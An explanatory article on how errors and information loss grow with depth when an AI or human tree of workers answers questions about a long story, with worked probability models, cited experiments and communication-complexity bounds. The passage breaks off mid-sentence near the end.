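# How errors and costs grow with depth when a story is read in pieces

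## What is a story decomposition tree, and how can it fail?

A story decomposition tree is a way to answer a question about a long text when no single reader sees all of it. Someone cuts the text into chunks and gives each chunk to a different reader, who writes a short report. Other workers, who can't see the text, merge these reports into fewer reports, and the merging continues until one worker at the top answers the question from the handful that remain. The workers can be people or calls to a language model. AI safety researchers have studied such trees since about 2018 because people have to supervise AI systems on jobs too large for any one person to check. Several proposals deal with this by cutting the job into pieces that a person can handle, and splitting up a story is a small, cheap trial of the same idea.

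### The parts of the tree

A *node* is one worker's task. At a *leaf*, the worker reads a chunk of the original text. At a *merging node*, the worker reads only the reports from the nodes directly below. The *root* is the top merging node, which produces the final answer. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) used a tree like this to summarise entire novels, and only the leaves read the original text.

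*Depth*, written h, is the number of levels of merging nodes above the leaves, so a root that merges the leaf reports directly has h = 1. Wu and colleagues call this number the height of the root and use "depth" for the distance down from the top. The *branching factor*, b, is the number of reports each merging node receives.

The *message limit* is the maximum length of a question or report, and the *budget* is the time, tokens or money a node may use, including what it passes to the nodes below. Both terms come from software described in a progress update by Ought (2018), a non-profit that ran early experiments of this kind with people. The software gave each task an allowance of time, and a participant could use it or pass part of it on with a subquestion. It could also cap the number of characters going in and out of a task, for example at 400.

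A worker who knows the question writes a *question-aware report*, and one who does not writes a general summary. Some trees also allow *pointers*, short references to a piece of text that a worker can pass on unread and a later worker can open. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* explains that without pointers, workers limited to small messages could not sort a list of a million items, because nobody could hand the list to the first worker. The plain story tree has no pointers, so later workers cannot open a chunk after its leaf has sent its report.

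Some current systems follow this tree structure less strictly. Tree of Agents, which *Storyline Trees* (2026) describes as a point of comparison, gives each chunk to its own agent. The agents then read one another's notes, open further chunks and choose the answer by majority vote, so no single root decides.

### Factored cognition, amplification and HCH

*Factored cognition* means solving a hard problem by splitting it into many small, mostly independent tasks, done by workers who do not see the whole problem. Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains it with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question but may delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, each of whom also has 15 minutes. Every copy is then given 100 copies of its own.

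*Amplification* means making a worker more capable by letting it delegate subquestions to copies of itself. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) write Amplifyᴴ(X) for a person H who poses subquestions, gets answers from copies of a model X, and composes a final answer. X then learns to predict the combination's answers, and the next round starts with a better X. They also discuss long documents. H looks only at small parts of the document, and they hope the subquestions will shrink until each depends on isolated facts.

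*HCH*, short for "humans consulting HCH", is the idealised limit in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, who can each consult further copies, without end. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, proposed it as a precise stand-in for a person's enlightened judgment, but people dispute whether it would deserve that description. A story tree is similar but finite, with a fixed depth, a fixed branching factor and workers who make mistakes.

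### Why researchers use stories

The first sample task in Ought's taxonomy is "Read this book and tell me why x did y." An experimenter can establish the right answer by reading the book, which takes an afternoon. The same list includes advice on investing $100,000 for the greatest social good, which nobody can mark right or wrong in a reasonable time. With a known answer, the experimenter can measure the loss caused by splitting the text. The same kind of worker answers once with the whole text and once through the tree, and the loss is the difference in accuracy.

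The measurement needs a floor as well as a ceiling. The floor is how well the root can guess the answer without the tree. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), two people who had read a story argued for different answers in front of a judge who had not. The researchers chose fiction so that general knowledge would be useless, and in 91% of their debates the judge started out between 45% and 55% confident in either answer. The floor is harder to establish with models, because the stories are in the public domain and Michael and colleagues think it likely that GPT-4 was trained on them. A model at the root of a tree may therefore have been trained on a story that the experimenter believes is hidden from it.

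Hiding the story also captures only part of the problem of supervising AI, because it creates a gap in information, while much of the worry concerns a gap in ability. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) relays a caution from Kenton and colleagues (2024) that when only the debaters have the text, the experiment can test only part of what theory predicts for debate. The same limit applies to trees, since the worker at the root may be as capable as the workers at the leaves and just have less information.

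*QuALITY*, a dataset by Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), best shows how such questions come about. Its passages average 5,159 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and most are science fiction stories. Two writers read each passage in full, and each wrote ten multiple-choice questions with four options. Three or five other people then read the whole passage and answered the questions without a time limit, and Pang and colleagues threw out questions that most of them found ambiguous or unanswerable. Five more people had only 45 seconds per question to skim the passage or search it for a keyword. The HARD subset consists of the 3,360 questions, out of 6,737, that most of these hurried readers got wrong.

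Fresh readers with the full text, voting in groups of three, agreed with the accepted answer 93.5% of the time, and 89.1% on HARD, so the ceiling for a tree is somewhat below 100%. The floor is above the 25% expected from random guessing, because the best model of 2021 scored 43.3% using only the questions and options.

QuALITY's question writers read the whole text, whereas the older NarrativeQA, which uses entire books and film scripts, drew its questions from summaries. Questions written from a summary are about the kind of thing summaries keep, so they would make a tree of summaries look more accurate than it is. QuALITY avoids this problem, and researchers still test on it. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026), for example, uses its 115 validation articles.

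Its weakness for the present purpose is length. An average passage comes to roughly 3,900 words, which is six or seven chunks of 600 words, and a tree over seven chunks cannot be very deep. Still, the evidence for an answer often spreads beyond one chunk. For the HARD questions, 26.1% of the readers' ratings put the necessary context at a third of the passage or more, which on average would be over two such chunks. (Readers agreed poorly on these ratings, so the figure is rough.)

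### One story, four trees

We can see the effect of depth by cutting a longer story of 38,400 words into 64 chunks of 600 words. Each leaf and each merging node produces a 100-word report. If every merging node has the same branching factor b and the tree has depth h, then bʰ = 64, which allows four tree shapes. Each tree has 1 + b + b² + … + bʰ nodes.

| Branching factor (b) | Depth (h) | Leaves | Merging nodes, bottom level first | All nodes | Words the root reads | Handovers from leaf to root |
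|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 64 | 1 | 65 | 6,400 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 64 | 8 + 1 | 73 | 800 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 64 | 16 + 4 + 1 | 85 | 400 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 64 | 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 | 127 | 200 | 6 |

The worker at each merging node, including the root, reads b reports of 100 words each. In the flat tree, the root's worker reads 6,400 words, a sixth of the story's length, and has to find the two or three sentences that matter. In the binary tree, the root's worker reads 200 words, which anyone can do with care, but those words have been through six rounds of rewriting. For the same text, a deeper tree means less reading per merging node and more handovers.

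Which side of this trade-off to favour depends on how much text a worker can read at once. Wu and colleagues used models that could hold 2,048 tokens. Their first merging node typically received 10 to 13 leaf summaries, and whole books of hundreds of thousands of words needed a depth of 3. Their tree is therefore somewhere near the b = 8 row, but it covers a much longer text. A model with a window of 128,000 tokens, common by 2024, could hold the whole 38,400-word story at once, so the tree is optional for such a model.

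### One question, four failures

Suppose that in a story, a ferryman named Osk refuses to row a doctor across a river, and the question is why. Osk tells the doctor that the river is too high. His real reason is that the doctor is carrying a watch that belonged to Osk's drowned brother. The narrator never states this. In chunk 7, the narrator mentions in passing that the brother's watch had a crack across its green face. In chunk 38, the doctor takes out a watch with a cracked green face, and Osk makes his excuse about the river. In chunk 39, a smaller boat crosses without trouble.

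In the tree with b = 4, the report on chunk 7 goes to a merging node that covers chunks 5 to 8. That node reports to one that covers chunks 1 to 16, which reports to the root. The report on chunk 38 goes through the nodes for chunks 37 to 40 and 33 to 48. The root is therefore the first node to receive reports of both watches, and six reports, three on each side, have to mention the cracked green face. In the flat tree it would be two reports, and in the binary tree twelve. If they all do, the root's worker can connect the two watches, and the smaller boat in chunk 39 confirms that the river was an excuse.

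A leaf can misread its chunk. The doctor's name might appear for the last time in chunk 37, and chunk 38 might open in the middle of the scene with "He took out the watch". The reader takes "he" to be Osk, and reports that Osk checked the time and said the river was too high. Everyone further up the tree then reasons correctly from a false report. Cutting a text into chunks makes this sort of error more likely, and Wu and colleagues tried to reduce it by showing each worker the earlier summaries from the same level. Readers can also make mistakes through carelessness. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) reports that in experiments with people, even skilled participants sometimes misread the question or the text.

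A report can also leave out the detail that matters. Suppose the reader of chunk 7 has 100 words to summarise 600 words about a childhood, a flood and a funeral. The question is about a doctor, who doesn't appear in the chunk, so the reader sensibly drops the colour of a watch face. Every sentence in the report is true, but the answer depended on that colour. Wu and colleagues found that their book summaries often left out important details. Missing context can also mislead. In Ought's (2020) experiment on film reviews, short quotes that called a group of activists "kids" and "brats" seemed to show that they were in high school, though the review elsewhere described one of them as a college graduate.

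A merging node can introduce an error even when both leaves below it are accurate. At the node for chunks 37 to 40, one report says Osk refused because the river was too high, and the next says a small boat crossed easily. The worker reconciles them by writing that the river was too high when the doctor arrived and fell later that evening. No leaf reported any fall in the water, and inventing one removes the best clue that Osk was lying. Judges in the film-review experiment made a similar mistake. They saw subclaims that a reviewer had stressed a film's politics and was excited that it was spreading despite a ban in China, and they accepted that the reviewer was glad its political statement was spreading. The reviewer was actually pleased about the film's artistic take on history.

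A tree can also fail at the first question. When questions are passed down the tree, the worker at the root has to choose subquestions without knowing the story. If the question is about a refusal to cross a river, the worker may assume the river is the reason and ask "How dangerous was the crossing?" Every node below answers accurately, and no report mentions a watch. Agent systems of 2026 have the same problem. *ReSUM* (2026), a summarising system with separate agents for planning, retrieval, summarising and criticism, sorts its failures by stage. In its worked example, the planner begins by asking for irrelevant parts of the transcript, and the same first pass also contains a retrieval error and a summarising error. A tree that sends up general summaries avoids wrong subquestions because it doesn't use any, but the workers at its leaves then have even less idea of which details to keep.

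*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) divides errors differently, into "model noise" (the worker's own errors, which can grow faster than the length of the input), "aggregator noise" (errors in merging) and "task noise" (errors from dependencies between chunks). The two watches, 31 chunks apart, are an example of task noise, because even an error-free leaf could not have connected them.

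The *per-node error rate*, e, is the useful quantity for calculating how errors grow in a tree. It is the chance that a node gives a wrong report even though its inputs were right. Misreading and bad merging fit this definition easily, but omission fits it poorly, because a report can be true and well judged for its length and still be useless for answering the question.

In the ferryman's case, all four failures can lead to the same wrong answer, that the river was too high, so an experimenter cannot tell from a score at the root which one occurred. The reports in between can help. Wu and colleagues list as an advantage of decomposition that a person with access to the tree can trace an isolated fact in a summary back to the original text. A checker can follow a false statement, such as the river falling in the evening, down the tree until it has no source. But if the watch is missing from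 a report, there is no statement to trace, and the checker cannot notice the omission without having read chunk 7.

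## How do mistakes at single nodes add up?

If every node has the same error rate e and the nodes make mistakes independently, we can calculate how often the root will answer correctly. The result depends heavily on the question, because some questions need a correct report from every node and others from only a few.

### Three questions about one story

Take the ferryman's story again, and ask how many times anyone crosses the river. Each leaf has to count the crossings in its chunk, and each merging node has to add up the counts from below. A wrong count anywhere makes the total wrong, unless another mistake happens to cancel it. A node whose inputs are right gives a right report with probability 1 − e, so the chance that all N nodes do so is

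(1 − e)ᴺ, with N = 1 + b + b² + … + bʰ.

Next, ask which hymn the mourners sang at the funeral. Only chunk 7 describes the funeral, so the answer passes through one leaf and the h merging nodes above it, and its chance of arriving intact is

(1 − e)ʰ⁺¹.

The other 63 leaves can misread their chunks without affecting the answer, as long as none of them reports a hymn. If each had a 1% chance of inventing one, the tree would contain at least one rival answer 47% of the time, and some merging node would have to choose between answers.

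Finally, ask whether the smaller boat got across. Only chunk 39 has the answer, which is yes, and a careless worker may turn the yes into a no. A second careless worker further up may then turn it back. Write pₙ for the chance that the answer is right after n nodes have handled it. Either it was right before and the latest node kept it, or it was wrong before and the latest node flipped it:

pₙ = pₙ₋₁(1 − e) + (1 − pₙ₋₁)e.

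Subtracting ½ from both sides gives pₙ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(pₙ₋₁ − ½), so the advantage over a coin toss shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e at every node. Starting from p₀ = 1,

pₙ = ½ + ½(1 − 2e)ⁿ.

The leaf can flip the answer once, and so can each of the h merging nodes above it, so n = h + 1.

The hymn and the boat differ only in how likely a second mistake is to correct the first. With m possible answers, and mistakes that fall evenly on the wrong ones, the same derivation gives the probability that the final answer is right as 1/m + (1 − 1/m)(1 − em/(m − 1))ⁿ. Setting m = 2 gives the yes/no formula. As m grows, the expression approaches (1 − e)ⁿ, because with hundreds of possible hymns, a second mistake almost never lands on the right one.

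### Do errors grow exponentially with depth?

Here are the four trees over 64 chunks, with e = 1%. The last column is for the previous section's question of why Osk refused to row the doctor. Its two clues travel up separate paths that meet only at the root, so 2h + 1 nodes have to be right.

| Branching factor (b) | Depth (h) | Nodes (N) | Crossings (every node) | Hymn (one path) | Boat (yes/no, one path) | Osk's motive (two paths) |
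|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 65 | 52% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| 8 | 2 | 73 | 48% | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| 4 | 3 | 85 | 43% | 96% | 96% | 93% |
| 2 | 6 | 127 | 28% | 93% | 93% | 88% |

The hymn and the boat questions have the same accuracy because two mistakes on one short path are rare at this error rate. At e = 10% and h = 6, accuracy is 48% for the hymn and 60% for the boat. The boat question is yes/no, so 60% is only 10 points better than guessing.

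For the count of crossings, errors grow exponentially with depth if b stays fixed while the tree gets taller. With b = 4, a fourth level of merging raises N from 85 to 341 and the expected number of wrong reports from 0.85 to 3.4, and it cuts the chance of a correct total from 43% to 3%. But the taller tree also covers four times as much text. If the text stays at 64 chunks, the deepest tree has fewer than twice as many nodes as the shallowest, because at least half of the nodes are leaves whatever the tree's shape. The 64 leaves alone reduce the chance of a correct total to 53%.

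The claim is wrong for the hymn, because its chance of failure is roughly (h + 1)e. That grows linearly with depth, and depth grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. A text 64 times as long, cut into 4,096 chunks and read with b = 4, needs h = 6. The hymn would still arrive intact 93% of the time. The count of crossings would almost never be right, because it would depend on 5,461 nodes.

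### Errors that never reach the root

The formulas for the crossings and the hymn leave no room for repair, since one wrong report ruins the answer. We can add repair to the single-path calculation by supposing that a node which receives a wrong answer puts it right with probability r. Then

pₙ = r/(e + r) + [e/(e + r)](1 − e − r)ⁿ.

Setting r = 0 gives the hymn formula, and r = e gives the yes/no formula. If e = 1% and workers repaired only one wrong input in ten, accuracy would never fall below 91%, however deep the tree.

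Some errors disappear along the way. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) altered 346 figures in the output of the first of four AI agents writing a financial report in sequence. Each later agent saw only its predecessor's text. With no checking, 60.7% of the wrong figures survived to the final report, a loss of about 15% per handover. The correction rate was only 26.6%, so apparently about one figure in eight dropped out without being corrected. In a story tree, a worker who drops the wrong hymn without supplying the right one has still lost the answer.

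In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test of six arrangements of cooperating agents, one of them hierarchical, on questions that require combining several Wikipedia articles. They planted false information either in one agent's input or in the input that all the agents shared. Across three models, planting it in one place lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while planting it in the shared input lowered accuracy by 16 to 27. So most errors at a single agent did not change the result. However, the agents weren't very accurate to begin with. One arrangement started at 38%, so a 3-point drop would mean losing about one in thirteen of its correct answers.

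Repair also requires using the available evidence. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), an AI annotator read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems in full. In 72% of them, the record contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The easy crossing in chunk 39 is this kind of evidence, and a merging node can explain it away. Because the sample contains only failures, we can't use it to estimate how often agents repair errors, but it is a reason not to assume a high r just because the tree contains the right clue.

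### Misreadings that every worker shares

Errors at different nodes are probably not independent when every node is a call to the same model. If one copy accepts Osk's excuse about the river as true, the others probably will too. Even different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on their errors more often, so using better models may not make the errors more independent.

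When a question depends on every node, shared errors can improve the odds of a correct answer. Suppose workers err 10% of the time on one story in ten, which is written in a confusing dialect, and never on the rest. The average error rate is 1%, but the tree with 85 nodes counts the crossings correctly in 90% of stories, compared with 43% if the same errors fell at random. This is because most of the mistakes occur in stories where another mistake has already made the count wrong. Shared errors do harm when one worker has to catch another's mistake, as in voting. Yu and colleagues measured a large loss when they misled every agent at once, which is consistent with this.

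The same bunching makes it hard to tell from overall scores whether an error rate is constant. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an AI agent has a fixed chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person, so doubling the task's length would square the success rate. This fitted data from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Nine months later, Ord gave up the idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because Gus Hamilton had found in a new analysis that success falls more slowly on long tasks than it would with a fixed failure rate.

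But a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, produces the same slow decline. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the two explanations cannot be distinguished by the shape of the curve, and offers a test that uses repeated runs. If the failure rate is constant within each task, two runs of a task should both succeed as often as a single run succeeds on tasks twice as long, however much the tasks differ in difficulty. If both runs succeed more often than that, it suggests that the failure rate rises during the task. In METR's data, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model, but did find evidence of a rising rate for the five most capable models in the older of two data releases. The evidence in the newer release is less clear, and it disappears if only tasks with measured human times are counted. The test also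 relies on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, such as that difficulty is spread the same way among short and long tasks.

### Is the error per step constant?

Three studies examine errors within a sequence more directly. All three involve one model working through a series of steps, not a story tree, so they show which assumptions are risky but don't give a value of e for a merging node.

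Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue against a well-known prediction that they trace to the computer scientist Yann LeCun. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 100 tokens is fully correct only 37% of the time, and longer texts are hopeless. They reply that only about 5% to 10% of tokens, the "key" ones, depend on distant context, and that the others become safer as context accumulates. With k key tokens among n, they put the chance of success at

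(1 − e_key)ᵏ(1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where e_key and e_non are the error rates of the key tokens and the rest. If k grows like the logarithm of n, success falls only as a power of n. If k grows like the square root of n, the decline is faster but still slower than exponential, and if k stops growing, so does the risk.

In a story tree, every node is key for the crossings, but for the hymn the key nodes are the h + 1 on the path, and their number grows only with the logarithm of the number of chunks. The argument is weaker for language models. If k were a fixed 9% of n, the decline would still be exponential, though slower, so the argument depends on k growing more slowly than n. Arbuzov and colleagues present that slower growth as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

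In the clearest experiment, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*) gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so the task required no planning or knowledge from training. If accuracy per step is a constant p, a model should have probability s of completing ln(s)/ln(p) steps without error. At 99% accuracy, it should therefore have a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. Almost all the models were near-perfect on the first step, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A constant accuracy would produce this result only if it were about 95.5% from the first step.

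To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the model made. Models with over 200 billion parameters were close to perfect after an error-free history but also got worse when the history contained mistakes. Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before each answer stayed just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that don't reason first.

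In a tree, each merging node is normally a fresh call without access to its own past answers, so this effect may not arise. But merging nodes do receive false reports from below, and the experiment doesn't show whether those have a similar effect. A wrong value can also persist without causing any new errors. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that models carried a corrupted counter forward from their own history until someone stated the correct value. In a plain story tree, no node above the leaves can supply that correction, because only the leaves have access to the text.

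Per-step error rates can also be far below 1%. When Sinha and colleagues asked for many additions in a single turn, GPT-5 managed 2,176 of them with at least 80% accuracy, or about one error in 10,000 steps if the error rate was constant. At that rate, even the 127-node tree would count the crossings correctly 99% of the time. But adding small numbers is much easier than deciding what matters in 600 words of fiction.

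### When splitting helps

If the error rate per step were constant, splitting a task would not improve accuracy. Doing 100 steps in one go would succeed as often as doing 50 and then another 50, and joining the halves would add a chance of error. Splitting improves accuracy only if the error rate per step rises with the amount of work in one piece.

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested this on three mechanical tasks: replacing each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, adding long integers, and multiplying strings of quantum operators. They gave five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, typically 100 problems at each length, without tools. The data contradicted a constant, independent error rate on all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high and then collapsed, and the length at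 which it passed 50% ranged from 7 to 344 steps. They describe the chance S of completing N steps without error as

S(N) = exp(−βNαᴺ⁻¹),

where β is the error rate for a single step and α is the factor by which the rate grows with each step added to the task. A constant rate corresponds to α = 1, and the fitted values ran from 1.003 to 1.10. (Other curves with a similar drop fit about as well, so the finding is the collapse and not this particular formula.)

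Now split the task into k equal pieces of M = N/k steps, and let θ be the chance of joining correct pieces without spoiling them. The split version succeeds with probability θS(M)ᵏ, which is better than S(N) if

βN(αᴺ⁻¹ − αᴹ⁻¹) > −ln θ.

The left side is the gain from using shorter pieces, and the right side is the loss from joining them. With values chosen here for illustration (β = 0.001, α = 1.02, θ = 0.9 and two pieces), splitting a 30-step task lowers success from 95% to 87%, while splitting a 100-step task raises it from 49% to 69%. Splitting breaks even at about 65 steps.

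Hou and colleagues measured the effect on the quantum operators. Gemini 2.5 Pro joined correct pieces almost perfectly, with θ above 0.99. The length at which it solved half the problems rose from about 80 steps without splitting to 136 with two pieces and 155 with three. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, had a θ of 0.82 with two pieces and 0.76 with three, and after splitting it was not reliable over any range of lengths. Whether splitting helps therefore depends on the model that merges the pieces as much as on the length of the task.

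The branching factor determines how many reports each merging node reads, so the comparison between the four trees changes if nodes that read more make more errors. Suppose leaves still err 1% of the time, but a merging node has a 0.25% chance of error for each report it reads. A node with four reports then errs 1% of the time, as before, while the root of the flat tree, with 64 reports, errs 16% of the time. The flat tree now gets the hymn right 83% of the time, compared with 95% for b = 8 and 96% for b = 4 or b = 2. This is because the workers on the hymn's path read b × h reports in total, which is 64 in the flat tree, 16 with b = 8, and 12 in the other two. The flat tree was the best for this question at a constant error rate, but it is now clearly the worst. For the crossings, the four trees are much closer together, at 44%, 44%, 43% and 38% from the flat tree to b = 2, because most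 of the mistakes still happen at the leaves.

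## What is lost when every report has a length limit?

The error rate e does not count omissions, such as leaving out the cracked green watch face, so a tree can lose an answer even if e = 0 at every node. Loss therefore needs a separate calculation.

### Does a deeper tree keep less?

Suppose a story has L chunks with c details in each, and every report has room for m details. A leaf keeps m/c of its chunk's details. A merging node receives bm details and has room for m, so it keeps 1/b of them. After h levels of merging, the root's report holds

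(m/c)(1/b)ʰ = m/(cL)

of the story's details, because bʰ = L. The depth cancels out. If the 64 chunks have 60 details each and a report holds 10, the root's report has 10 of the 3,840 details, or 0.26%, in all four trees. The root of the flat tree drops 630 of the 640 details it receives. In the binary tree, every merging node cuts 20 details to 10, at each of six levels.

A root that only has to answer a question has more details available, because its worker reads b reports before answering. Those reports contain 640 details in the flat tree, 80 with b = 8, 40 with b = 4 and 20 in the binary tree. The flat tree has an advantage here, but its worker has to read 6,400 words.

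Choosing in several stages can give as good a selection as choosing once. Suppose every worker ranks details in the same fixed order of importance and keeps the top ten. A detail among the top ten of the whole story is also among the top ten of any part that contains it, so no worker drops it. All four trees would end with the same ten details.

### Choosing without seeing the rest

That argument works only if workers can rank details by importance from one chunk alone. They can't rank the crack in the watch face this way, because it matters only in combination with chunk 38. Each level then adds another chance that someone will reasonably drop it, given what they can see.

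If a needed detail survives each level with probability 0.8, it survives four levels 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. Answering the ferryman's question requires two such details. With b = 4, six reports have to mention the green face, so both details reach the root 0.8⁶ = 26% of the time. This probability is 64% in the flat tree, 41% with b = 8 and 7% in the binary tree.

The value 0.8 is only an illustration, and the real value probably varies by level. A leaf cuts 600 words to 100, while a merging node in the binary tree discards only half of what it receives. A detail that one worker kept will probably also seem worth keeping to the next. Suppose half of the needed details are so prominent that nobody drops them, and the other half survive each level with probability 0.6. The average at the first level is still 0.8, but 56% of the details now survive four levels. The lost details are almost all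 inconspicuous ones, which in fiction are often the clues.

### Why later workers cannot repair the loss

A result from information theory, the *data-processing inequality*, says that processing data cannot add information about the thing the data describe. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply it to messages between language models. Write Y for the right answer, C for the full context and M for the messages that workers produce from C. Then

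I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. The proof that the full context allows at least as low an error rate works by imitation. A person with the whole story could write all the reports, put the story away, and answer from the reports exactly as the root would. The best method for someone with the whole story is therefore at least as good as the best method for the root. The same applies at every level of the tree, since each report is made from the reports below it.

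However, the inequality compares the best possible readers, and real ones may use a long text badly. Tran and Kiela model this by giving the single reader a degraded version of C, but the inequality does not determine whether that version is better or worse than M. *PACE* (2026) adds that the comparison assumes a fixed total of reasoning tokens. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) uses a simple calculation to reach a similar conclusion, that a single reader does at least as well as a tree of any depth and chunk size if the single reader's accuracy does not fall with length. The rising error rates that Hou and colleagues measured show that this condition often fails.

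Tran and Kiela gave single models and teams of models equal reasoning budgets on questions that combine several facts. The single model was best, or statistically tied for best, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens. All of these systems started with the full question, and no story was hidden from them, so the result concerns what is lost when models pass messages and doesn't test whether splitting a long text helps.

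The inequality also allows the loss to be zero. For some questions, a short report can contain everything in a chunk that bears on the answer.

### Which questions fit in a short report?

Communication complexity, a branch of computer science, studies how many bits two people must exchange to answer a question when each has half of the data. The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) begin with the one-way case, in which Alice sends Bob a single message based only on her data, and Bob has to answer from that message and his own data. Alice is like the reader of a leaf, and Bob is like the rest of the tree.

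Some questions need only a running result. To find whether the total number of crossings is odd, Alice sends Bob one bit for whether her own count is odd. To find the total itself, she sends her count, which takes six bits for any number up to 63, and each further bit doubles the range. To find the longest crossing, she sends the longest one in her chunk and its duration. A merging node can combine such reports into one of the same form, so nothing needed for the answer is lost at any depth as long as nobody makes a mistake.

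Small changes in the question can make it much harder to answer. If the question is "How many different people cross the river?", the reports must list names, because Alice and Bob may both have counted the doctor. If it is "Which character does the narrator name most often?", each report must include a full tally, because a character who comes second in every chunk can come first overall.

The lecture notes prove minimum memory requirements for both problems when a program reads a stream of data once. The program's memory halfway through corresponds to Alice's message. In the worst case, an exact count of distinct items needs memory proportional to the size of the problem, although a good estimate needs very little. For the highest frequency, even an estimate within 20% needs that much memory. In that worst case, however, no item clearly occurs most often. If one character accounts for a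 large share of all the mentions, short reports are enough to find that character.

Alice can report one fact in a short message if she knows which fact Bob needs. If she doesn't, she faces a problem called INDEX, in which she has n bits and Bob wants one of them, but she doesn't know which. If Bob must always be right, she has to send all n. If errors are allowed, she can send less, but when n is at least 300 and her message is at most a tenth as long as her data, Bob will be wrong about a randomly chosen bit at least one time in eight. (If she sends a tenth of the bits and Bob guesses the others, he is wrong 45% of the time, so the lowest possible error rate is somewhere between these two figures.) But if Bob can first tell her which bit he wants, he needs about log₂ n bits to name it and she needs one to reply. For 1,024 yes/no facts about a chunk, that is 11 bits instead of 1,024.

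Comparing two distant passages can require sending nearly all of one of them. Suppose we want to know whether a song in chunk 3 matches a song in chunk 60 word for word. If each song takes n bits, a method that is never wrong needs at least n bits of communication, even if Alice and Bob can talk back and forth. In the one-way case, with fewer than n bits there are fewer possible messages than possible songs, so two different songs must share a message, and Bob cannot tell them apart.

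If a tiny chance of error is acceptable, Alice and Bob can answer the same question with very few bits. They agree in advance on a random selection of positions in the song, and Alice tells Bob whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd. If the songs differ, Bob's answer will differ from hers half the time. After 20 such selections, they miss a difference about once in a million cases. But these 20 bits show only whether the songs are identical, not which line changed, and a single altered comma counts as a difference. To estimate closely how much two strings differ, they again need a number of bits proportional to n, even with random methods.

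Random methods do not help with *disjointness*, the question of whether two sets have anything in common. For sets drawn from n possible items, a method that is never wrong needs at least n bits. A method that is right two-thirds of the time still needs a number of bits proportional to n, however many messages Alice and Bob exchange. Connecting the two watches is a problem of this kind, because it means finding out whether anything in chunk 7 turns up again in chunk 38. Nobody knows in advance which object to look for, so each reader has to list them all. A 600-word chunk may mention only 40 objects, which would fit in a 100-word report. But the reader also has to list their features, such as a cracked green face, and those would not fit.

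These bounds describe the worst case, and stories are more predictable than random bits. A practised reader may include a watch in the report because the narrator lingers over it. So a short report can succeed on any of these questions, but no method of writing short reports can guarantee success on the hard ones.

### Late clues and moods

Ordinary literary technique makes both difficulties worse. A good mystery writer tries to make a clue look unimportant when it first appears, and a reader whose report is limited to 100 words will leave out what looks unimportant.

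A mood is hard to preserve for a different reason, because it comes from many details together. Suppose the narrator makes the river seem menacing through one small remark in each of 20 chunks, such as a smell of cold or a dog that refuses to drink. If each remark ranks fifteenth among the 60 details in its chunk, and each leaf keeps only the top ten, all 20 remarks disappear. A shallower tree would not prevent this, because the loss happens at the leaves.

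A leaf that is given the question about mood can do better, for example by scoring the river's menace from 0 to 5. Merging nodes can add these scores as easily as they add crossings. But a total of 31 doesn't show that the dog and the cold both hinted at the same drowning.

### How much does one message lose in practice?

So far we have assumed that a report conveys whatever its writer decides to include. Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with language models in *The Communication Bottleneck*. They used arithmetic because a program can check whether two expressions are equivalent. One model, the writer, received an expression such as C − F × (F − (7 + F + D)) and turned it into a word problem of two or three sentences without mathematical symbols. A second model, the reader, saw only the word problem and tried to recover the expression. For the expression above,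 GPT-5 as writer produced a problem about a basketball score, starting with the innermost bracket and working outwards, and GPT-5 as reader recovered the expression.

Sixteen models took both roles, which gave 256 pairs, each tested on 2,450 expressions with two to eight operations. The best pair was GPT-5 writing and Gemini 3.1 Pro reading, with 92.9% recovered. Across the 12 open-weight models, which had up to 32 billion parameters, the average was 9.4%. Accuracy fell as the brackets became more deeply nested:

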